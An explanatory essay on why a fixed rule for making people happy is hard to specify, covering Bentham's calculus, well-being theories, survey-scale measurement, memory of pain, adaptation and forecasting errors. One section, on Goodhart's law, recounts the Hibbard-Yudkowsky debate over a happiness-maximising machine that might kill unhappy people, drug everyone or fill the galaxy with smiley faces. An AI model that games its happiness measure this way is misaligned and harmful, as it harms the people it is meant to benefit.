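# The difficulty of a fixed rule for making people happy

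## What a fixed rule for happiness would have to specify

In 1789 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham published a procedure for adding up the pleasures and pains that an act causes, so that a legislator could work out whether a law would do more good than harm. It is the earliest well-known candidate for a fixed rule for making people happy. Such a rule uses the same target and scoring method for every person, whenever it is applied. Economists, psychologists and, more recently, researchers who want AI systems to benefit their users have tried to improve on Bentham's procedure, but no version has won general acceptance. Happiness is hard to measure and to produce on purpose. People also care about other things, and what they care about changes over a lifetime, sometimes because of the help they receive.

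Bentham (1789), in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, listed seven things that make a pleasure or pain count for more or less. Four belong to the feeling itself: its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. Two concern what follows it. "Fecundity" is the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow, and "purity" is the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not. The seventh, "extent", is the number of people who feel it. To judge an act, Bentham would add up all the pleasures it gives one person, immediate and later, and subtract all the pains. He would then repeat this for everyone else the act affects and add the balances together. He did not expect anyone to do all this before every decision, but he wanted legislators to keep it in view and come as close to it as they could.

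Warke (2000), in *A Reconstruction of Classical Utilitarianism*, gives an example small enough to work out by hand. Two friends, Ben and Geri, have time for only one of two photography exhibitions. One shows Robert Mapplethorpe's work, including subjects that religious authorities have condemned, and the other is a smaller Ansel Adams show. Warke assigns each exhibition a "dose" of each feeling, which is how long the feeling would last, reduced for delay and for the chance that it never comes. Each friend has a weight for each kind of feeling, which represents intensity.

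| | Pleasure of looking | Pleasure of company | Pain of impiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapplethorpe, dose | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| Adams, dose | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben's weight | 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| Geri's weight | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

For Ben, the Mapplethorpe show scores 12 × 0.3 + 6 × 1.2 − 8 × 0.5 = 6.8, and the Adams show scores 9. Geri does not mind impiety at all, and her scores are 7.2 and 6. Together that makes 15 for Adams and 14 for Mapplethorpe, so the friends should go and see the Adams. (The example has no entries for later effects, so fecundity and purity play no part in it.)

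### What someone has to decide before the adding starts

The margin is one unit, and it depends heavily on which pleasures and pains are counted. Without the pain of impiety, Mapplethorpe wins 18 to 15. Bentham wanted to count every kind of pleasure and pain, but someone who thinks religious offence is no real harm would leave it out. Arithmetic can't settle which of them is right.

The weights matter just as much. If Ben's weight on impiety were −0.35 instead of −0.5, with everything else the same, Mapplethorpe would win again. Yet in 1822 Bentham called intensity the one dimension "not susceptible of precise expression". He had noticed earlier that a buyer pays more for an estate he will hold for longer, more surely or sooner, but that nobody prices in how intensely he will enjoy it, because that depends on what he does with it. *Bentham on Mensuration* (Quinn, 2013) quotes manuscripts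 in which Bentham observes that money, unlike pleasure, divides into countable parts. Bentham proposed money as the measure anyway, since he saw no other.

When money is used to measure happiness, it is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes a common trade-off in which proxies that are easier to measure tend to track well-being less closely. Its example of an easily measured proxy is financial welfare, which often fails to lead to satisfaction with life. Many researchers ask people directly how they feel, though they disagree about which question to ask and what the numbers on the scale mean.

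In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) argued that the pessimism about measurement was overdone. They pointed out that loudness is also a private experience, yet psychologists can measure it because reported loudness rises with the physical strength of a sound in much the same way from one listener to the next. They cited similar regularities for the pleasure of drinking sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks. This is a fair argument for comparing simple sensations, at least roughly, but it is harder to extend to Ben's feelings about impiety.

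Time raises its own difficulties. The economist Francis Edgeworth imagined, in 1881, a machine that would record a person's pleasure continuously as a curve, so that the quantity of happiness between two dates would be the area under it. Kahneman and colleagues worked out what one has to accept for something like this to be correct. Write *u*(*t*) for how good or bad a person feels at moment *t*, with zero for neutral. Suppose that adding a neutral stretch to an experience leaves its total value unchanged, that raising the feeling at any moment never lowers the total, and that swapping one stretch for a better one always improves the whole, whatever comes before or after. Then the total must rank experiences by

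∫ *v*(*u*(*t*)) d*t*,

where *v* is a function that never falls as *u* rises and that equals zero when *u* does. The assumption about swapping stretches does most of the work, and it comes at a price. Only the time spent at each level of feeling matters, never the order. A life that starts badly and improves gets the same score as the same life run backwards, although some philosophers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* records, think the improving life is the better one.

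Bentham's rule gives a pleasure less weight the further off it is, and Warke reports that he discounted at the going rate of interest. At 5 per cent a year, a pleasure twenty years away counts for about 38 per cent of the same pleasure today. Kahneman and colleagues would count it in full. The two rules will lead to different choices about many plans that require a sacrifice now for pleasure much later.

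Adding happiness across people also requires choosing how to scale each person's weights, and more than one method can claim to treat people as equals. Warke applies Bentham's maxim that everybody should count for one by scaling each friend's weights to sum to 1, with the weight on pain entered as a negative number. Because Ben has a negative weight and Geri has none, his weights on the two pleasures come out 50% larger than hers. If the weights are instead scaled so that their absolute values sum to 1, all of Ben's halve, and Mapplethorpe now wins, 10.6 to 10.5.

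Simply adding up happiness also gives odd results within a single life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice between eighty years of rich human life and the life of an oyster, which feels very faint pleasure and can live as long as one likes. If the human life is worth a thousand units a year and the oyster's is worth one, the oyster's total is higher after 80,000 years. Some people accept this result. Many say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived, so a rule that suited them could not simply add up happiness.

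Once somebody has made all these decisions, the rule has an objective, which is the quantity to be maximised. Economists usually start from preferences, meaning how a person ranks one thing above another at a particular time. They summarise these in a utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers. They moved to preferences because pleasure is hard to measure and compare, whereas choices can be observed. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate a drawback of this approach with a man who has severe amnesia and two toasters, one of which gives him a shock. He never remembers the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters every morning, and a utility function based on his choices gives both the same number.

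Anyone writing the rule for a machine faces the same decisions. The AI Safety Book's *Happiness*, a textbook chapter, describes a "wellbeing function" that would score every action open to an AI system by its effect on people. Its designers would have to specify how much studying or exercise a later gain is worth, how much the happiness of future people counts, and how much risk to accept. Researchers have trained a model on people's ratings of how pleasant various written scenarios are. It gives −4.6 for pulling a lever so that a train hits one person, and −7.9 for leaving the lever alone so that it hits three. The ranking looks sensible, but it is much less clear whether anyone could add up such scores across a population.

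### Three theories of what is good for a person

All of this assumes that happiness is the right target. Kahneman and colleagues limited their theory to cases where "a separate value judgment" has already made felt experience a relevant criterion. Happiness is a favourable state of mind, either pleasant feeling or satisfaction with one's life. Well-being is the broader idea of how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines it as what is intrinsically good for someone, in contrast to wealth, which is useful only for getting other things.

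Philosophers usually follow Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) in sorting theories of well-being into three families. One of his examples, slightly expanded here, shows how they differ. A woman strongly wants her friends not to deceive her, but they do, and she never finds out.

Hedonism is the view that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well for the person who lives it. On this view, the deception does the woman no harm as long as it never reduces her pleasure. Hedonism is appealing because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it. Bentham's version is the plainest, and John Stuart Mill added that pleasures differ in quality as well as in length and intensity, so that reading Shakespeare could be worth more than any amount of animal comfort. Critics reply that if a pleasure is better because it is noble, something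 other than pleasantness makes it better. The best-known objection to all forms of hedonism uses Robert Nozick's imaginary machine, which supplies whatever experiences a person likes.

Desire theory holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The woman wanted honest friends and did not have them, so her life went worse, whatever she believed. A rule based on this theory has to specify which wants count. Parfit imagines wishing a sick stranger well and never hearing that he recovered. It would be strange to say that the recovery improved the well-wisher's life, so perhaps only wants about one's own life should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a boy so angry with his mother that for the moment he wants to shoot himself, and an orphan brought up in a monastery who chooses to stay a monk because he has no conception of life as a cook or a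 gardener. Cases like these lead desire theorists to count what a person wants for their life as a whole and would still want with full information, rather than whatever they want right now.

Objective-list theory says that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them. Parfit's sample list of bad things includes deception, so the woman is worse off, and would be even if she did not care whether her friends lied to her. A desire theorist would disagree in that last case. In a starker case, John Rawls imagines a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above everything to count blades of grass. A desire theorist has to accept that this could be her best life. A list theorist can deny it, but then has to tell her what is good for her, and critics call that élitist. List theorists can reply by putting autonomy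 on the list, or by saying that a view about what would be good for her gives nobody permission to interfere.

*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* disputes the threefold sorting and proposes a broader one. Parfit suggested combining the rival views. Perhaps it is good for people to have knowledge, love or rational activity while strongly wanting them, and neither having them nor wanting them is worth much alone. If so, a rule that scores pleasure and knowledge separately and adds the results will overrate a life with plenty of both but no pleasure in the knowledge. No experiment could decide between these views, since each rests on considered judgement about cases. This is a reason to hesitate before building one of them permanently into a rule.

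### Three claims that need separate arguments

People who doubt that a fixed rule could work often treat three separate claims as one: that happiness is not the only thing good for people, that what people want changes, and that even an agreed target is hard to reach.

The claim that happiness is not the only good is a claim about value. The arguments for it are cases like the deceived woman, and if a hedonist is unmoved by them, a survey could not prove the hedonist wrong.

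The claim that people's wants change is factual and needs evidence about people over time. A hedonist can accept it, because pleasure remains the target even as the things that please someone change. But a desire theorist has to say whether the earlier or later wants should count. This problem gets worse if the helper contributes to the change, as Gabriel and colleagues fear AI assistants might.

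Even if everyone became a hedonist and so agreed on the target, reaching it would still be difficult in practice. The AI Safety Book points out that people overeat and put off work in ways that make them less happy. Philosophers also describe a "paradox of hedonism", in which someone who keeps trying to maximise their own pleasure cannot become absorbed in the book or game that would have given it to them. Plausible proxies for happiness can also be weak. Gabriel and colleagues cite a study of people towards the end of life, when one might expect health to matter most, in which illness accounted for only 20 per cent of the variation in reported well-being.

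Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another. If people are bad at making themselves happy, that does not mean they should want something else. Better measurement would make an agreed goal easier to reach, but it would not show whether pleasure is the right goal, or whether to follow a person's earlier or later wishes when they change their mind.

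## Which happiness to measure

Someone who chooses happiness as the target still has to say which happiness they mean. It could be how a person feels from moment to moment, which Edgeworth wanted his machine to draw as a curve. It could be how good or bad the person later remembers an experience being. Or it could be life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of their life, which surveys usually collect as a number from 0 to 10. The choice matters because these do not always rise and fall together, even in something as simple as holding a hand in cold water.

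### More pain and a better memory

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues put 32 male students through two unpleasant trials. In the short trial, a student held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while a hidden pump warmed the water by about one degree. He turned a dial throughout to rate his discomfort from 0 to 14. The experimenter then asked which trial he would rather repeat.

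After 60 seconds the average reading was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. In the long trial it then fell by 2.65 points over the extra half-minute, but that half-minute was still distinctly unpleasant. The long trial therefore contained all the pain of the short one and more, yet 22 of the 32 students chose to repeat it.

Kahneman and colleagues favour the explanation that people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last, and give little weight to how long it went on. In an earlier experiment, people read a series of discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4. The longer series has the higher total, 19 against 15, but the average of its worst and last ratings is 6, against 8 for the shorter one. The cold-water results fit this pattern. Among the 21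 students whose discomfort fell by two points or more at the end, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 split almost evenly.

Most students remembered which trial was longer but made little use of the fact. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so the dial did not produce the effect by drawing attention to particular moments. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would turn it down for another half-minute in the water.

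That experiment involved mild pain and few participants. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a similar experiment with 682 outpatients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute, and afterwards rated the discomfort of the whole procedure.

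| | Usual procedure | Longer procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Pain in last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Came back for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The gap in remembered discomfort is unlikely to be chance. The gap in return rates could be, although it is statistically significant after adjusting for patients' medical history and what the doctors found. The trial is weaker evidence that people will choose more pain over less. For any one patient the extra minutes could only add pain, but they were so few that the two groups suffered about the same in total (multiplying average pain by length gives 99 for the usual procedure and 97 for the longer one). Remembered discomfort also correlated more closely with average pain than with either the worst moment or the last few minutes, so the worst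 and last moments don't fully explain what patients remembered. The trial is better evidence that people neglect length, because how long a procedure took had almost nothing to do with how bad it seemed afterwards.

Suppose a longer procedure leaves a better memory, and that this brings more people back for screening that might save their lives. A rule that minimised remembered pain would require the extra minutes, but one that minimised pain as people feel it would forbid them, unless the later benefits were large enough to count under Bentham's heading of fecundity. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain for the sake of a memory, but that most who had tried both versions would choose the longer one. They leave open which of these preferences a doctor should follow.

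### Satisfaction by whose standards?

Life satisfaction is an attractive measure because each person decides how much each part of their life counts and reports the overall result. Prati and Senik (2026) report in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* that 85 per cent of OECD countries with a national well-being framework use it.

Life satisfaction has some odd consequences as an account of what makes a life go well. *Can I get a little less life satisfaction please* (2023) points out that people could make their lives go better or worse at any time and for any reason, just by judging them differently. Nothing could go better or worse for a baby, or for many animals, since they cannot judge their lives as a whole. *Life satisfaction, ethical reflection, and the science of happiness* adds that ethical norms properly influence how satisfied people are. For example, someone might call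 a hard life satisfactory because complaining would seem ungrateful, so we learn little from their answer about how hard that life is.

The philosopher Krister Bykvist points out in *Happiness in a Flux* (2010) that satisfaction depends partly on a person's standards, which may themselves depend on the life the person leads. A woman might judge life as a parent to be better if she has children, and a childless life to be better if she doesn't. It is then unclear which set of standards should decide where she would be happier.

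One natural answer is to compare how satisfied she would be with each life while living it. An equally natural answer is that if she would rank one life above the other whichever she led, that life is the happier one. These answers can contradict each other. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) gives such a case for theories based on desire, and *Well-being in a Flux* (Bykvist 2013) extends the result to theories based on happiness. The numbers below are Bykvist's, with parenthood added as the example. A number above zero means she is satisfied, and zero means she is neutral.

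| | Her rating of life as a parent | Her rating of a childless life |
|---|---|---|
| If she has children | 6 | 8 |
| If she has none | −2 | 0 |

Whichever life she leads, she rates being childless two points higher than being a parent, yet she would be satisfied as a parent and only neutral without children. More accurate surveys would not help, because the ratings in the table are already assumed to be correct. Anyone who writes a rule to maximise life satisfaction has to give up one of two principles that both look obviously true.

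### What the numbers on the scale mean

Most large surveys of happiness ask people to choose from an ordered list of answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Researchers then know which answer is higher but not by how much. The economists Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that such answers almost never show which of two groups is happier on average.

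Take two invented towns with ten people each.

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average, scored 1, 2, 3 | Average, scored 1, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Southtown | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Northtown is happier if the scores are evenly spaced, but Southtown is happier if the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is twice as big as the step below it. Both scorings are consistent with everybody's answers.

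Researchers often assume that the underlying happiness in each group follows a bell curve, and estimate the averages from that. Bond and Lang show that this works only if both groups have the same spread. Suppose group A has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, while group B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2. A looks happier. Replacing each person's happiness *h* with e^*h* stretches the top of the scale but leaves everyone in the same order. The average for a group with original mean μ and standard deviation σ becomes e^(μ + σ²/2), which is about 2.01 for A and 2.05 for B, so B now looks happier. If the happier group had the wider spread, stretching the bottom of the scale could reverse the ranking instead.

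Their companion paper, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, reworks nine well-known findings, including the dip in happiness in middle age, the effects of marriage, children and disability, and comparisons between countries. None of the nine follows from the survey answers without assumptions about how happiness is distributed. Lang told Medical Xpress (2019) that governments wanting to look beyond GDP should track measures such as suicide, longevity and environmental damage.

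People who accept the mathematics but question how much it matters have offered several replies. One is to compare medians, because stretching the scale can't change which group's middle person is higher. Northtown's middle person is pretty happy and Southtown's is not too happy, whatever the spacing between answers. The drawback is that four people in Northtown could become miserable without moving the median. Another reply is to use response times. People tend to answer faster when their feelings are far from the boundary between two answers, so response times give some information about differences among people who tick the same box.

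Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik worked out when rescoring the answers can reverse a ranking of two groups. If the same group has more people above the cut wherever the scale is cut, no rescoring can reverse the ranking. The two towns fail this test because Northtown has more people above the lower cut and Southtown has more above the upper one. In *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (2020), Kaiser and Vendrik also concluded, as Prati and Senik report, that people treat scales with more than three answers as roughly evenly spaced.

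*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Kaiser and Lepinteur 2025, revised June 2026) has the best evidence on how evenly people space the numbers on a life satisfaction scale. In April 2026, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and then to move the numbers from random positions along a line to show how far apart they had taken them to be. They scored each person's unevenness as the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the largest it could be, so that 0 means equal gaps and 1 means that a single gap takes up the whole line. The average was about 0.17, and roughly a third of people said they had meant the gaps to be equal. Other methods, including one that compared people's ratings of how tall they were with their actual height, mostly gave similar or lower figures.

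For comparison, the scores 1, 2, 4 have an unevenness of 0.33, and the mildest rescoring that reverses the order of the two towns has an unevenness of just over 0.2. So a reversal like this needs somewhat more stretching than the average person seems to do.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reran the analyses in 73 published economics papers on well-being. About 60 per cent of the estimates could change sign under some rescoring, but only about 25 per cent could do so with a plausible amount of unevenness, and hardly any of these were main results that were originally statistically significant. Satisfaction surveys can therefore still help show whether, for example, unemployment makes people less satisfied.

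A rule for making people happy has to specify how much one thing is worth in terms of another. In American data, if the gaps between survey answers are assumed to be equal, a person on the median income would need about $226,000 a year in extra income to make up for being unemployed. If the gaps are uneven by a plausible amount, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. These weights, which Bentham needed, are the part of the calculation that surveys measure least well.

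Even if the gaps between scores were equal, a 7 might not mean the same thing in different years. In Ukraine, average reported life satisfaction was the same in 2023 as in 2018, before Russia's full-scale invasion. People may have adapted, but Prati and Senik explore the possibility that they became less satisfied and also graded their lives more leniently, because the best life they could imagine was now more modest. They correct for this by comparing what people said at the time with how they later remember that time, and the corrected figures for Ukraine fall. They acknowledge that both explanations fit the data, so the corrected figures hold only if people did change how they grade. In *Why you should measure subjective changes*, Kaiser and Prati (2025) suggest asking people directly how their satisfaction has changed, and find that the answers respond more to life events and less to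 the mood of the day. Both methods rely on memory, though, which misled the students who held their hands in cold water.

### When the measure becomes the target

The researchers in all these studies were trying to find out how happy people were, but a fixed rule would also give someone a reason to push the number up. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it their target. The easiest way to raise the measure may break its connection with what it is supposed to measure. A hospital whose funding depended on remembered pain could add three less painful minutes to the end of every colonoscopy without reducing the pain of the rest. A government that wanted higher reported life satisfaction could persuade people to expect less.

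In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building a measure of happiness into very intelligent machines. His slides, *What is This Thing Called Love?*, outline how relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce the behaviour that produced it. Hibbard foresaw that a machine could raise average happiness by killing unhappy people. If three people score 2, 8 and 8, for example, killing the first raises the average from 6 to 8. He therefore ruled out a single value for average happiness and wanted the machines to value each person, as a mother values every child.

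Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, thought the plan would fail anyway. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes his objection that a euphoria drug would satisfy such a machine, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would appear to work well until it had the power to replace people with something that scored higher. In a later draft paper, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

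Hibbard (2006) answered that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise human expressions better than people do, and tiny pictures would not fool them. Yudkowsky brought up a well-known story about an army neural network that was meant to detect tanks in photographs but learned to detect cloudy days. He said a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake if it had learned from the same photographs. Hibbard (2006) replied in *Re: Two draft papers* that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem.

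Hibbard is probably right about smiley faces, since any useful recogniser would have learned from many examples to tell drawings and dolls from people. But those examples only cover the fakes someone thought of, and a powerful machine whose reward depends on a recogniser will tend to find whatever scores highest, including things missing from the training examples. Companies that train AI systems on clicks and ratings already face a milder form of this problem.

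The drug is a harder case for Hibbard, because a drugged person's smile is a real human smile and may express real pleasure. Even a perfect recogniser would count it. *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, an earlier paper on his proposal, says that machines would simulate human social life in detail to cope with conflicts between people and other "ambiguities of human happiness". A simulation might correctly predict that everyone who took the drug would feel wonderful and say so. The designers would still have to decide whether this was the kind of happiness they meant, and a hedonist might well accept it.

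## Adaptation, wrong forecasts and the cost of pursuing happiness

Even if the designers agree on which happiness they mean and can measure it reliably, they still need to know what raises it and how long the rise will last. For years, a popular view in psychology was that hardly anything raises it for long.

### How long gains and losses last

Adaptation is the return of feelings or satisfaction towards an earlier level after circumstances change. It is useful because people who stop noticing constant conditions can pay attention to whatever is new and might be urgent. But it also means that a larger flat may delight someone for a few months and then come to seem ordinary. In the strongest form of the theory, each person has a "set point", a level of happiness to which they return whatever happens to them.

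*Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), a small study, provides the best-known evidence. It compared 22 winners of large lottery prizes with 22 people who had not won one and 29 people paralysed in accidents. Everyone rated, from 0 to 5, their present happiness and their enjoyment of everyday things such as breakfast or a chat with a friend.

| | Present happiness | Everyday pleasures |
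|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Comparison group | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Accident victims | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The lottery winners were about as happy as the comparison group and took less pleasure in ordinary things. Brickman and colleagues had expected both results, reasoning that everyday pleasures such as breakfast would seem dull compared with the thrill of winning, and that winners would get used to their new luxuries. The paralysed people were clearly less happy than the comparison group, though still above the middle of the scale. Popular retellings often wrongly say they were just as happy as everyone else.

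With 22 people in each group, the study had a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap between winners and non-winners only if the true gap was almost 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large. Nobody knew how happy either group had been beforehand. In 2020 the economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini reported how thousands of Swedish lottery players were doing 5 to 22 years after the draws. Large prizes had raised winners' life satisfaction, with no sign of the gain fading over more than a decade. The effect on how happy they said they felt was smaller.

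Replication Index (2026) objects that adaptation theory cannot explain couples who live together happily for fifty years. A defender of the theory could answer that these people were cheerful to begin with. To settle the matter, researchers need to know how people felt before and after an event. They can learn this from panel studies, in which the same people answer the same questions year after year.

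*Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2004) used 15 years of data on more than 24,000 people in Germany. Satisfaction fell sharply when people became unemployed and then partly recovered, but on average it did not return to its old level even after they found new work. People who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly to a new spell, which suggests that people do not simply get used to unemployment.

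Most people return to their earlier level of satisfaction within a couple of years of marrying, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Life's ups and downs may stick*, which describes Lucas's work on German and British panels. Disability is harder to get used to. Lucas followed 679 people in one panel and 272 in the other from several years before they became disabled to several years after. Their happiness dropped by between 0.4 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the group, and recovered little. The economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee analysed one of these data sets with a different method and estimated the recovery at 30 to 50 per cent. Severity probably explains some of the variation. In British data from 2009 to 2018, Poole (2022) found that the number of areas of life in which a disability caused substantial difficulty best explained how much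 well-being changed.

Some of the recovery in these studies may come from people rating their lives more leniently, as may have happened in Ukraine, which would make true adaptation even weaker than the studies suggest. At best, a set point is a level to which many people gradually return after some events. It is not reliable enough to justify a planner in giving up on making people happier or in assuming that they will recover from harm.

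A fixed rule would need a separate estimate of how fast each kind of gain fades. Suppose a pay rise lifts someone's happiness by one point but the gain halves every year, while a shorter commute adds 0.3 points that never fade. If one unit is one point of happiness lasting a year, the pay rise adds about 1.4 units in total, and the shorter commute adds 9 over thirty years. Yet a survey at the end of the first year would show gains of 0.5 points from the pay rise and 0.3 from the commute, so a rule based on that survey would favour the pay rise.

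Planned attempts to raise happiness tend to have modest results. The psychologists Elizabeth Dunn and Dunigan Folk reviewed preregistered experiments, in which researchers commit to a hypothesis and a method of analysis before collecting data. Scientific American reports that giving people cash raised their life satisfaction, as did some changes at work, such as allowing naps. Dunn and Folk found no clear evidence that meditation, volunteering or random acts of kindness helped. Dunn compares the typical effect in such studies to a diet on which people lose about four pounds.

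### Predicting what will make people happy

One possible rule is to ask people what would make them happy and then provide it. This depends on people's ability to forecast their own feelings, which psychologists neglected for a long time. Wilson and Gilbert (2003) noted that almost all research on prediction had until recently been about events in the outside world.

In one of several studies of such forecasts published in 1998, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors at the University of Texas how happy they would be in the years after the university decided whether to give them tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected that a refusal would make them much less happy for about five years. But among former assistant professors who had received their decision within the past five years, those denied tenure were not reliably less happy than those who got it.

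The forecasters and the people who had lived through the decision were different people, which leaves room for doubt. Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert later avoided this problem by following students whom a university had assigned at random to halls of residence. The students expected the quality of their hall to make a considerable difference to their happiness, but a year later it made hardly any.

Gilbert and Wilson offer two main explanations for these wrong forecasts. People underestimate how well they will come to terms with a bad event. Someone denied tenure, for example, may decide that they never liked the department anyway. People also focus on the event and forget what else will be going on in their lives. Football fans predicted that a match result would affect them less when Wilson and colleagues first asked them to describe how they would spend the days afterwards.

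Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of the error comes from how researchers ask the questions. Suppose a researcher asks a voter how happy she will be if her candidate loses. She imagines the defeat and gives a low number. After the election, the researcher asks how happy she is in general, without mentioning the election, and she gives a higher number. She may have answered two different questions. Levine and colleagues tested this with an election and an exam. People predicted quite accurately how strongly they would feel *about* the result. They overestimated only when the questions were about their feelings in general, and clarifying the questions reduced the error. Wilson and Gilbert replied that many studies without this flaw still find that people overestimate.

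The dispute matters less to someone writing a fixed rule than to psychologists. If people answer a question about their general happiness as though it were about a single event, a planner who believes the answers will give that event too much weight, whatever the reason for the mistake. Better questions should help, and asking someone else might too. In an experiment that Gilbert and colleagues published in 2009, women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date with a man more accurately from another woman's rating of her date with him than from his photograph and profile. Similarly, a planner with records of how thousands of people felt after moving house might predict a new mover's feelings better than the mover could, as long as the mover resembled the people in the records.

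### Wanting and liking

People usually go after what they enjoy, but the brain processes behind wanting a thing and liking it are partly separate, so people's choices are not always a safer guide than their forecasts. Much of the evidence comes from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, and Berridge uses these reactions as a sign of how much an animal likes a taste. Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stop seeking food and will starve beside a full bowl, but they lick their lips as much as before when someone puts sugar in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine go after a sweet reward more eagerly than other mice, but they show no sign of liking it more.

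Berridge and Terry Robinson used this to explain addiction. Repeated use of a drug can make the brain's wanting system more sensitive, so that the sight of a syringe or a bar sets off a stronger craving even though the drug gives no more pleasure than before. Under a rule that took people's choices as evidence of what makes them happy, an addict would get more of the drug, and each dose would count as a success.

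Rats' facial reactions are only indirect evidence about a person's enjoyment of a holiday, and most everyday wanting probably follows liking fairly well. Wanting in Berridge's sense is also narrower than the desires in desire theory. It is an urge triggered by a cue, and the person may wish to be rid of it. Desire theorists who look to a person's life as a whole can leave such urges out. But a hedonist who uses choices as a proxy for pleasure has to separate wanting that follows liking from wanting that doesn't, and records of purchases or clicks don't show the difference.

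(Surveys also find that people sometimes knowingly choose what they expect to make them less happy, which raises a separate problem about what they value.)

### What happens when people try to be happy

At twenty, John Stuart Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for came about, and realised that he would not. In his *Autobiography*, he describes falling into a long depression and coming out of it convinced that people find happiness only by fixing their minds on something else, such as the good of others or an art they practise for its own sake. "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so," he wrote. Henry Sidgwick, who named the paradox of hedonism in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), was more cautious. He thought that seeking pleasure could succeed, but that a sensible person would have to put the goal out of mind some of the time to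 reach it.

Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein (2003) tested this experimentally in *The pursuit and assessment of happiness can be self-defeating*. They played people Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, chosen because it is hard to say whether it is pleasant. Some people just listened. Others tried to make themselves as happy as possible, moved a slider to show how happy they felt throughout, or did both. Those who used the slider gained less happiness from the music than those who only listened, and those who tried to be happy ended up in a worse mood. Schooler and colleagues acknowledge that the slider may have made people's reports more accurate without making them any less happy, because people who listen without watching their feelings may assume afterwards that they must have enjoyed the music.

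Schooler and colleagues also asked 475 people about their plans for New Year's Eve 1999, and later asked how the evening had gone. Eighty-three per cent enjoyed it less than they had expected. The evening fell short of expectations by 2.4 points on a ten-point scale for people who had planned a big party, compared with 0.9 for people who had planned no celebration. The researchers take this as a sign that efforts to have a good time can backfire.

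Their figures support a weaker conclusion, that someone who expects a wonderful evening has more room for disappointment. In their analysis, each extra point of expected enjoyment went with 0.82 points more disappointment, and therefore with 0.18 points more actual enjoyment. The people at the big parties may well have had the better night. Another result from the same analysis is more useful to Mill. Among people with equal expectations and equal budgets, those who planned to spend longer on preparations enjoyed the evening less. But the researchers did not randomly assign preparation times, and people who find parties stressful may prepare for longer.

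Mauss, Tamir and colleagues (2011) proposed a more specific mechanism in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?*. Someone who badly wants good grades can still get them after being disappointed with her marks, but if her goal is to feel happy, being disappointed with how she feels makes her less happy. This should happen mainly when things are going well, because then she has no outside cause to blame for how she feels.

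In the first study, 59 women rated their agreement with statements such as "Feeling happy is extremely important to me". Among women who had recently been under little stress, those who valued happiness more had a worse balance of good to bad moods, lower satisfaction and more symptoms of depression. There was no such link among women under heavy stress.

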